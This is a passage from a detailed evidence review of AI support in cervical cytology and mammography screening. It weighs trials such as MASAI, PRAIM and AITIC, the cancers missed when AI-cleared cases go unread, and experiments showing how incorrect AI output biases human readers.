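MAVARIC gives some reason to suspect that faster screening reduces sensitivity, because productivity rose by 60% to 80% in the arm that found less disease. Rochester did not change its screening limits, its cytotechnologists read no more slides than before, and any loss of sensitivity there was too small to establish. Boredom may also contribute, since cytotechnologists in a survey that the Rochester study cites complained of monotony when they worked with automated systems. This evidence is indirect, because the laboratories differed in much besides pace.

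*Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, in which 108 cytopathologists read 1,620 archived slides in four ways, including "second," "concurrent" and "triage" reading. As these terms are normally used, in "second" reading the reader consults the software after an unaided reading, in "concurrent" reading its output is visible from the start, and in "triage" it sorts the slides first.

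| Reading mode | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unassisted** | (66.2%) | (72.5%) | 200 seconds |
| **Second** | +20.2% | +13.2% | 235 seconds |
| **Concurrent** | +17.3% | +10.8% | 53 seconds |
| **Triage** | +16.7% | +22.3% | 130 seconds |

The slowest mode had the highest sensitivity, but the fastest came close, and all three did better than unaided reading. Speed seems to matter less than what the reader looks at. Triage increased sensitivity the least and specificity the most, as one would expect if the software removed some slides, including diseased ones, before anyone could call them abnormal.

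### The 2026 crossover trial

A randomised trial of deep-learning assistance, published in 2026, reported an even larger time saving. Xue and colleagues enrolled 1,920 women at four Chinese centres. Four cytopathologists with only one to three years' experience read every slide twice, once by ordinary microscopy and once with the software, at least four weeks apart. Sensitivity was 85.7% with the software and 71.3% without it, a difference of 14.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 21.1). Specificity was similar, at 86.5% with the software and 85.1% without it. Median reading time fell from 175 seconds to about 30 with the software.

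The reference standard was again expert opinion. Two senior cytopathologists judged each slide without biopsies, and a third settled disagreements, according to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026). The readers also knew when they had assistance and that researchers were studying them.

Neither the trial's abstract nor ReachMD's account specifies whether the assisted readers could open the whole slide. Even if they could, they can't have searched much of it in 30 seconds. In practice, the trial probably tested how well inexperienced readers judge the cells that software selects.

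The software alone had a sensitivity of 91.8%, six percentage points higher than that of the readers who used it. These readers therefore dismissed more true abnormalities that the software had flagged than they found among those it had missed. The software missed only milder changes, and no high-grade lesions or cancers. Experienced readers would start from a higher baseline, so they might gain less from using it.

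### Galleries of selected cells

Hologic's Genius system, a successor to the ThinPrep imager, shows a gallery of cell images instead of 22 fields. The FDA's decision summary describes five rows of six images, each showing a cell or cluster, with six more available per row. The software prioritizes abnormal cells in the first four rows and uses the last for infectious organisms. A slide holds between 5,000 and 100,000 cells, so the 30 main images show a tiny fraction of them.

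The whole slide appears next to the gallery, and Hologic (2023) stresses that reviewers can always move around the slide and zoom in. They must look at the entire gallery, and must go back to the glass slide under a microscope if they remain uncertain. If the gallery looks normal, they don't have to search the rest of the slide. Reviewers can therefore still find an abnormal cell that the software leaves out, but they are likely to do so only if they have some reason to doubt the gallery.

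Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* reports that, in the 1,994-slide study behind the FDA's decision, sensitivity with Genius was 91.7% for ASC-US or worse, 81.5% for high-grade lesions or worse and 66.7% for cancer. The cancer figure may be less alarming than it looks. If the study counted misses as the ThinPrep study did, a cancer that a reader reported as a high-grade lesion would count as a miss at the cancer threshold, even though the woman would go on to have a biopsy.

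Dense, dark clusters of cells are a known source of error in cytology because harmless and malignant ones can look alike. Harinath (2025) examined 157 slides that contained them. Originally, 84.7% were reported as negative, compared with 76.4% when a cytologist and a cytopathologist reviewed them with Genius. That is about 13 fewer negative reports, but the percentages alone don't show which reading was right.

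Studies that do use biopsies can still mislead. *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening With Artificial Intelligence* tested another system, AICyte, and found a sensitivity of 97.89% for CIN2+ both with the software and in the original reading. The original reading's specificity was only 6.77%, so nearly all the women without CIN2+ in this comparison had also had an abnormal smear report. Disease that the original reading missed had little chance of being included, so verification bias inflated that reading's sensitivity. Reading time with AICyte averaged 22 seconds, falling from an average of 55 seconds over the first 3,000 cases to 13 over the last 6,000. A supervisor might want to watch this trend.

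The cytology study closest to withholding is older and much larger. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports on a Chinese programme for 0.7 million women. Cytologists examined every slide that the software called abnormal and a random selection of the others, so they had a chance of finding disease on slides the software had cleared. Assisted reading was 5.8% more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading, with slightly lower specificity. The programme adopted the software because it had too few cytologists, so its manual reading may have been worse than a well-staffed laboratory's. The authors' affiliations include a commercial laboratory in Wuhan.

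### The UK position and the effect of HPV testing

UK bodies have so far treated galleries as promising but unproven in routine use. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS), calls for controlled introduction in the NHS with independent evaluation. Scotland has approved digital cytology in principle, on condition that a validation shows it is no worse than current practice. The UK National Screening Committee is still reviewing the evidence. Its 2023 endorsement of digital pathology covered tissue samples from the screening programmes but not cervical cytology.

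The position paper relies heavily on a model of 479,125 English slides, in which Genius cut staff time per slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. The model can support a claim about staffing, but because it assumes that both methods are equally accurate, it provides no evidence about missed disease. IBMS acknowledges this limit.

All four UK programmes now test for HPV first, and cytologists mainly read samples from women who test positive. Most of the women in the ThinPrep approval study and the Australian comparison were having routine screening by cytology, and many of their slides would never reach a cytologist today. Disease is far more common in the slides that remain. If a system wrongly clears 2% of high-grade slides, it misses 1.4 in every 10,000 slides when 0.7% are high-grade, and 20 when 10% are. Because fewer slides are normal, the laboratory also saves less time for the same share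 of missed disease. Scotland's validation could settle more than the older trials if it uses HPV-positive samples and has someone read in full a random share of the slides whose galleries looked normal.

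## Counting cancers in the mammograms that AI clears

Few cytology studies counted the disease on slides that nobody read. Mammography researchers can do this more easily by running software on archived examinations and counting the cancers in those it would have cleared. Programmes in Sweden, Germany, Denmark and Spain have since tried using AI to score current examinations, but radiologists still read those with low scores.

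### From a score to a low-score group

Mammography software rates how suspicious a woman's images look and combines the ratings into one score for the examination. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores examinations from 1 to 10. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues give the usual grouping as 1 to 7 for low risk, 8 and 9 for intermediate risk, and 10 for high risk.

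The AI score is a rank, not a probability. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 Norwegian examinations, of which 70.8% had a score of 7 or less. Radiologists had found cancer in about 3 of every 10,000 of these low-scoring examinations, compared with 69 of every 10,000 examinations overall.

A threshold then divides the ranked examinations into groups. Vara, a German system, uses two models, each with its own threshold. One is tuned for high sensitivity and picks out examinations that are very probably normal, while the other is tuned for high specificity and picks out the most suspicious. The rest get no label. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers set the thresholds on older German data so that about 60%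 of examinations would count as normal. In live use the share was 56.7%. The shift was more serious when Google tried its mammography system at 12 British sites, where the scores changed enough that the threshold needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

The programme can then leave the low-score group unread, give it to one radiologist instead of two, or have both radiologists read it as usual with a "normal" tag on the worklist.

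### Simulations on archived examinations

Early simulations of leaving some mammograms unread were encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* summarises work by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which AI could clear 17% of examinations while missing 1% of those with cancer. In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues published a Swedish simulation using 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. According to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, it suggested that software could take over about half of the radiologists' work without missing any cancer that they had found.

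*AI-assisted breast-cancer screening may reduce unnecessary testing* (Schneider, 2024) describes an American simulation with a similar result. Clearing 34.9% of 11,592 mammograms lost no cancers and would have spared 262 of every 10,000 women a callback. Whiterabbit.ai, which developed the software with Washington University, paid for the study. The set contained only about 64 cancers, so the result is compatible with a true loss of up to about 5% of cancers.

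The Norwegian archives are large enough to give more reliable estimates. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested Vara at several thresholds and followed women for 24 months, so it also shows where the interval cancers fell relative to those thresholds.

| Simulation | Examinations cleared | Share of screen-detected cancers among them | Share of interval cancers among them |
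|---|---|---|---|
| **Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues** | 17% | 1% | – |
| **Sweden, 2020** | About 50% | 0% | – |
| **United States, 11,592 mammograms** | 34.9% | 0% | – |
| **Norway, 99,489 examinations** | 55.4% | 2.2% (15 of 688) | – |
| | 70.8% | 3.1% (21 of 688) | – |
| **Norway, 1,017,208 examinations** | 50% | 0.4% (21 of 5,977) | 18.9% (342 of 1,812) |
| | 70% | 1.8% (107 of 5,977) | 34.5% (625 of 1,812) |
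| | 80% | 3.4% (200 of 5,977) | 46.3% (838 of 1,812) |
| | 90% | 7.1% (423 of 5,977) | 61.6% (1,116 of 1,812) |

As the AI clears more examinations, the proportion of cancers among the additional ones rises quickly. In the largest study, going from 50% to 70% would have withheld one more screen-detected cancer for every 2,400 additional examinations cleared. The rate would have been one in 1,100 between 70% and 80%, and one in 460 between 80% and 90%. Some data are much less favourable at every step. In the American examinations that Fan and colleagues re-analysed, clearing half lowered sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

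Of the 107 cancers below the 70% threshold, 91 were invasive, with a median diameter of 10 mm. Both radiologists had given 12 of the 107 a score of at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, even though the software had ranked these examinations among the safest. Many of the other cancers were barely visible. For 40 of them, one radiologist had scored the examination as negative and the other as "probably benign", and a single reader might well have missed them.

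Ordinary screening had not diagnosed the 625 interval cancers below the same threshold, so withholding those mammograms from readers would not have caused them. Only the 107 cancers that readers had found would have been newly missed, so sensitivity would have dropped only from 76.7% to about 75%. For the 625 women, withholding would have removed the chance that a better reader, or the same reader with help, would find something.

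Clearing examinations could also give radiologists time to find cancers they would otherwise miss. The 30% of examinations left for them contained 1,187 interval cancers, and finding 9% of those would make up for the 107 cancers lost. Most proposals for AI triage rely on this trade-off, but a simulation can't test whether radiologists would use the saved time to find more cancers.

The simulation reuses decisions that radiologists made while reading a normal mix of cases. After clearing, about 1.9% of the remaining examinations would contain a cancer that radiologists had originally found, compared with 0.6% before. Radiologists would also know that the software had not cleared any of the examinations they were reading. This could make them more alert, quicker to recall a woman, or more inclined to trust the software's marks.

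*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which software cleared normal examinations and recalled suspicious ones without a radiologist. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%. Fan and colleagues pointed out that part of the fall in false positives was automatic because the simulation reused old decisions.

### One radiologist instead of two

In the AI arm of MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, roughly 90% of examinations went to one radiologist instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the rest had two readings, the average would be 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured. Conti and colleagues say radiologists looked at each examination first without the software's marks, then with them if there were any.

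Sánchez reports that the full trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Some of the additional cancers may never have harmed anyone. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI arm had 41 more cancers than the control arm, and 22 of those were in situ (not spread into surrounding tissue). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small and invasive.

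The interval-cancer result came in 2026, with 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than an agreed margin, and it did. It did not show that interval cancers became rarer, although press coverage often said they had. The interval cancers in the AI arm looked somewhat less dangerous: 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control arm, and 38 were stage T2 or higher, compared with 48.

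Sensitivity was 73.8% in the control arm and 80.5% in the AI arm, a statistically significant difference, but I would be careful with it. Detected and interval cancers together came to 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 6.76 in the control arm. Randomisation should have given both arms about the same amount of cancer, so the AI arm was probably finding cancers that would have stayed hidden for at least two years in the control arm. These cancers count towards sensitivity only in the AI arm. If we use the control arm's total of 6.76 for both arms and keep the AI arm's interval cancer rate, sensitivity with AI would be 77.1%. About half of the improvement therefore comes from fewer interval cancers, and the rest from a larger count of cancers.

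A radiologist had read every examination, so none of the 82 interval cancers was missed by the AI alone, but a low score could still contribute to a miss by removing the second reader. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* gives some idea of how often this matters, using Norwegian mammograms scored by the same version of Transpara. Of 949 cancers found by ordinary double reading, 26 had scores of 1 to 7 and another 43 had scores of 8 or 9. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would have had to find those 69 alone.

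Most interval cancers probably come from the single-reader group too. In the same Norwegian set, only 122 of 305 interval cancers had a score of 10. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancer, and 143 had the top score, according to the summary in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The software had marked the correct location in 83 of those 143. MASAI therefore removed the second reader from the group that probably produces most interval cancers, and the number of interval cancers did not clearly rise. This is decent evidence that a second reader adds little to low-score examinations.

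The trial's main results compare whole arms, so they do not show what happened at each score. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Allegretto that her team is running the same software on the control arm's examinations so it can compare how radiologists performed on low-score examinations with and without AI. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening. Until it reports, nobody can tell which of the 82 a second reader might have caught.

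The Capital Region of Denmark made a similar change to its routine programme in November 2021. Vejborg, who heads the programme, says in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) that two simulations on 114,421 women's examinations preceded the change. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women from the year before the change with 58,246 from the eleven months after it. At first, one senior radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 5, and from May 2022 those with scores up to 7. Reading by one radiologist covered 66.9% of examinations, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Improves Breast Cancer Screening With Fewer False Positives*.

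Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes could have contributed to these results, particularly the staffing change that left low-score examinations to experienced full-time readers only. Follow-up was also short. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* quotes an editorial in which Lee and Friedewald object that 180 days is too little time to assess missed cancers. The Danish results therefore provide little measure of missed cancers and can't show whether the AI or the readers missed them.

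They are still useful for checking a simulation. Balta and colleagues, also summarised in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, had simulated single reading for scores of 1 to 7 and predicted 32.6% less work and 11.8% fewer recalls. In Denmark, workload fell by about 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%. The simulation predicted workload almost exactly because that takes only arithmetic. Recalls depend on what radiologists do, and the simulation predicted little more than half the actual fall. Some of the gap may reflect different countries and readers.

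### Two radiologists and a "normal" tag

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, is the best source on what radiologists find in examinations that software classifies as normal. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose between their ordinary viewer and one with the Vara software built in. The Vara viewer marked examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" that showed an alert if the radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert gave the location, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

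An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the Vara viewer. The software also scored the control group's examinations, so we can compare what radiologists found in normal-tagged examinations with and without its help.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| **Sent to consensus** | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
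| **Women recalled** | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| **Women biopsied** | 82 | 86 |
| **Cancers found** | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

The 45 cancers in the bottom row, 1.6% of the 2,881 in the study, would have been missed because of the AI if the programme had left these examinations unread. In the Norwegian archive, the same company's software did slightly better, missing 0.4% of cancers when it cleared 50% of examinations and 1.8% when it cleared 70%, though PRAIM used earlier versions.

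At the control group's detection rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in their normal-tagged examinations, but they found 20. One explanation is automation bias, in which the tag led them to expect no cancer. Their median reading time for these examinations was 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations without a label. If the tag caused the whole gap, radiologists who read these examinations already missed 16 of the 36 cancers that would have been missed if nobody had read them.

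There are good reasons not to conclude that yet. A gap this large would arise by chance around 6% or 7% of the time. Radiologists in the AI group also sent just as many normal-tagged examinations to consensus and recalled slightly more of the women, which one wouldn't expect if they were clearing cases too readily. Examinations were also not randomly assigned to the groups. Some radiologists read all the normal-tagged examinations in the Vara viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because the Vara viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom. If they also moved an occasional worrying normal-tagged examination to the ordinary software, the control group would have ended up with more of the cancers.

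The same habit left the control group with more suspicious examinations, so Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis for the main comparison and weight the data by how likely each examination was to end up in either group. After weighting, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same. Several of the study's checks support the weighting, but the result still depends on it, and some of the researchers work for Vara's maker.

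If nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. On its face, this is the strongest argument in the mammography literature for withholding normal-tagged examinations from radiologists.

But the gain comes from the software's safety net, not from its clearing function. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had first judged the examination unsuspicious, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Clearing would have missed 20 cancers. A programme that bought both functions would come out well ahead, but one that bought only clearing would miss cancers without finding any extra ones. The 16.7% is therefore evidence that a good second look at suspicious cases can find more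 cancers than clearing misses, not that it is safe to leave examinations unread.

The mix of detected cancers also changed. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, the most aggressive kind, fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000, and the confidence interval for that fall (1.4% to 48.4%) just excludes zero. With so many subgroups, one such result could easily be due to chance. Even so, the total number of cancers detected is a poor guide on its own, because it can rise when a pathway finds more slow-growing cancers but misses more fast-growing ones.

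PRAIM separates the software's misses from the radiologists' better than MASAI does. The software would have withheld any mammogram it tagged normal in which radiologists found a cancer, while at least one radiologist had passed over each cancer found after an accepted alert. PRAIM does not yet count the cancers that both missed, because it followed women for a minimum of 200 days and the interval cancers will only be known after two to three years.

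### The trial in Córdoba

AITIC, a prospective study in Córdoba, Spain, comes closest to testing what a pathology department would do. Under its registration, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, radiologists would read only examinations with a Transpara score above 7. Allegretto reports the results for 31,301 women in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI strategy classed low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

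| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers detected per 1,000 women** | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| **Women recalled** | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| **Reduction in radiologists' workload** | – | 63.6% |

No woman in the study depended on the software alone, although headlines called the approach autonomous reading. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains that every examination went through both strategies. Two radiologists therefore read the low-risk examinations as part of standard reading. This protected the participants, but it means that AITIC can't show how many interval cancers would follow if those examinations went unread.

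The paired design makes it possible to count the cancers that standard reading found in low-risk examinations, but that number can't be calculated from the detection rates alone. The rates correspond to about 197 cancers with standard reading and 228 with the AI strategy, a net gain of 31. The AI strategy could have found 33 additional cancers and missed 2 that standard reading found, or found 50 and missed 19. Anyone who wants to use AITIC to justify withholding low-risk examinations from readers should look for the losses first and consider the net gain separately.

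The most instructive result is that recalls rose, to roughly one in seven of the examinations that radiologists read under the AI strategy. If the radiologists had treated these examinations as they did before, recalls could only have fallen, as they do in simulations, so the radiologists must have judged them differently. AITIC can't show why, because the radiologists had AI support and were also reading a much more suspicious set of examinations.

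Local rules may have made the effect larger. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the Córdoba programme recalls a woman if either radiologist asks for it, with no consensus meeting to overrule a doubtful recall. The effect also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Both measures stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

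In a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot, who led the study, and her colleagues call for automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the software before any programme stops having radiologists read the mammograms that AI clears. The need for image-quality checks is easy to overlook. Radiologists also notice badly positioned breasts and blurred images when they read an examination, so without these checks nobody would notice such faults in the examinations they no longer open.

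A 2026 British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used the same safeguard. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's results, and the software could only add cases for further review.

### What interval cancers can and cannot settle

An interval-cancer rate is the fairest single test of a screening pathway. It counts women whom the pathway failed to diagnose, whether the failure came from the AI score, the reader, the consensus meeting or the image, and detecting more harmless disease can't improve it. MASAI's result is good evidence that a programme can replace its second reader with software for most examinations without a large increase in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, goes further and treats the trial as confirming the place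 of AI-supported reading in mammography. That seems reasonable to me for a pathway with at least one human reader.

An interval-cancer rate measured with a single reader checking the low-score examinations does not carry over to examinations that nobody reads. Without that reader, the cancers found in those examinations would be missed at screening. Because the reader did find them, they never counted as interval cancers, so a pathway could have an excellent interval-cancer rate precisely because its readers keep catching cancers that the software scores too low.

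A trial that actually left these mammograms unread might not reveal the loss either, unless it was very large. The Norwegian archive suggests that leaving the 70% with the lowest AI scores unread would miss about 0.1 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women. If all of those cancers came to light before the next screening round, interval cancers would rise from 93 to about 99 in a trial that started from MASAI's control arm. MASAI's confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so a 6% increase would be indistinguishable from chance. The actual increase would be smaller, because some of the missed cancers would be found at the next round and count as screen-detected.

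Improvements elsewhere could completely hide the harm from leaving some examinations unread. If AI marks on high-score examinations prevented 15 interval cancers and unread examinations led to 6 others, the programme would report 9 fewer and call the change a success. The women as a group would be better off, but the 6 interval cancers would be avoidable, and the programme would have no reason to look for them.

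Many interval cancers are also not reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases (68.9%), because the tumour had either grown since or was hidden in the tissue. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that 41% showed nothing visible and only 17% were clear misses. The rest showed faint signs that a reader might or might not act on. Reviewers who know that a cancer followed tend to see more, so even these figures may overstate what was visible at screening.

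If the Swiss proportion held in MASAI's control arm, only about 29 of its 93 interval cancers would have been visible at screening, and better or worse reading could change only that number. A large change in how well people read might therefore change the overall rate only modestly, and the rate alone would not show whether reading had improved or worsened.

PRAIM's follow-up should help, because the software's result for every examination is already recorded. Interval cancers in examinations where radiologists rejected an alert would include the clearest reader misses, since the software had marked the location. Interval cancers in examinations tagged normal would show how much disease the software and the radiologists both overlook. The number of cancers missed by withholding normal-tagged examinations from radiologists would still have to be estimated from the cancers radiologists found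 in them, currently 45 in 262,055 examinations.

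## Testing radiologists with wrong AI output

Radiologists in PRAIM found fewer cancers than expected in examinations tagged "normal", and automation bias is only one possible explanation. To isolate the bias, researchers have to control what radiologists see. They choose cases with known diagnoses, including some the software gets wrong, and have the same radiologists read them with and without its output.

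Suppose a reader finds 7 of 10 cancers alone, but only 4 of the same 10 when working with software that failed to mark them. The missing marks led the reader to miss three more cancers. Someone who saw only the aided reading might blame the software for all six misses, although the reader would have missed three of them anyway. This mistake is easy to make because people and software tend to struggle with the same cancers.

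Readers are also inconsistent from one day to the next. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, report that readers changed their decision about recalling the woman between the two readings in about 28% of cases. Some of those changes would have happened without the software, so a good experiment randomises whether each reader starts with or without it, and ideally has some readers judge the cases twice without it.

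### Computer-aided detection

The British trial tested R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program. CAD programs, the forerunners of current AI, mark areas of a mammogram for the reader to check. ImageChecker had a sensitivity of about 90% in an earlier evaluation, but it put an average of two marks on each case, so most marks were false alarms. The trial found no significant effect on readers' sensitivity or specificity.

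Only about 16 of the trial's cases were cancers that ImageChecker had missed, too few to show what happens when it fails. Alberdi and colleagues therefore chose 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers from the trial reviewed them with CAD and recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply very hard, the researchers gave the same test to 19 other readers without CAD.

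| Cancers recalled | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctly marked (10)** | 81% | 90% |
| **Marked only in the wrong place (11)** | 53% | 66% |
| **Not marked at all (9)** | 21% | 46% |

The gap is widest for the unmarked cancers, but missing marks may not explain all of it. Readers with CAD also did nine points worse on the cancers the program had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the two groups differed in how readily they recalled women. After six senior readers reviewed the cancers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. Subtracting the nine-point difference from that 21-point gap gives a rough estimate of about 12 points for the bias, based on only five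 cancers. The same calculation for the cancers marked in the wrong place gives about three points.

Some readers did not notice how often the program failed. Ten of the twenty completed a questionnaire afterwards, and five of them thought the program's marks had been more useful than in the original trial because there were fewer distracting marks.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead readers. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly. They may also have noticed an abnormality, been unsure about it, and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. The designers didn't intend this second use, because the program was meant to help readers find abnormalities, not judge them. Still, a film with no marks was unusual, so it was not unreasonable to treat it as probably normal.

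Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original trial to see whether CAD had opposite effects on different readers that the average didn't show. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect reader scores 1 and someone who recalls women at random scores 0. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

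With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra detections in nearly 2,000 readings. The six most skilled readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings.

The loss among the best readers is striking but uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing the results. The six top scorers out of 50 also probably owed part of their unaided score to luck, which would not carry over to their readings with CAD. The researchers think luck played little part, because skill scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity. A more reliable result is that CAD marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of those that at least half the readers had missed.

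### Suggestions with planted errors

Newer systems often grade the whole breast instead of marking places in an image as CAD does, so researchers can show radiologists a grade that is wrong by a chosen amount. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that links a radiologist's level of suspicion to the next step, such as a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

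| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the 12 cases where the AI suggested the wrong category, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct one two or three times on average, and very experienced radiologists did so five or six times. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

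These dramatic figures measure how often radiologists chose the correct category, not how often they missed cancers. A radiologist who chose a neighbouring category was counted as wrong, even where the patient's care would have been much the same. The study also compared different mammograms, and without unaided readings of the 12, nobody can say how many the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

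The ten correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged trust, which makes the experiment somewhat artificial. But a clinician who has used a good system for a year has seen a much longer run of correct output.

A larger experiment gave a similar result. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. The AI suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Ratings were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The radiologists had to click a button to see each suggestion, and they were correct 61% of the time when they didn't click. Part of the gap between 78% and 28% therefore probably comes from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones misleading.

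Overall, the radiologists were correct 64% of the time, and the planted suggestions were correct 73% of the time. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have outscored the average participant. More than half of the radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so specialists might have done better. But the result shows why telling radiologists not to follow the AI is poor general advice. They need to recognise the cases it gets wrong, which are often the difficult ones.

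### Cancers that a real system missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reported the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% among ten British readers. It is the most relevant of these experiments to triage, because it used a commercial product and errors the software actually made. The readers worked in the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes, then read the same cases six weeks later with Lunit's software. The software marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

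| Software's result | Cases | Readers' median without AI | Readers' median with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed a cancer** | 14 | 71% sensitivity | 39% sensitivity |
| **False alarm** | 14 | 21% specificity | 39% specificity |
| **Correctly marked a cancer** | 26 | – | – |
| **Correctly left a normal case unmarked** | 6 | – | – |

Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, a typical reader found 10 alone and 5 or 6 with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the p-value as 0.002, which is about the lowest the researchers' test can produce with ten readers. All or nearly all of the readers must therefore have found fewer cancers with the software, so chance differences between them are an unlikely explanation. The small number of cancers is a bigger concern, because a different 14 cancers might have given a quite different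 figure.

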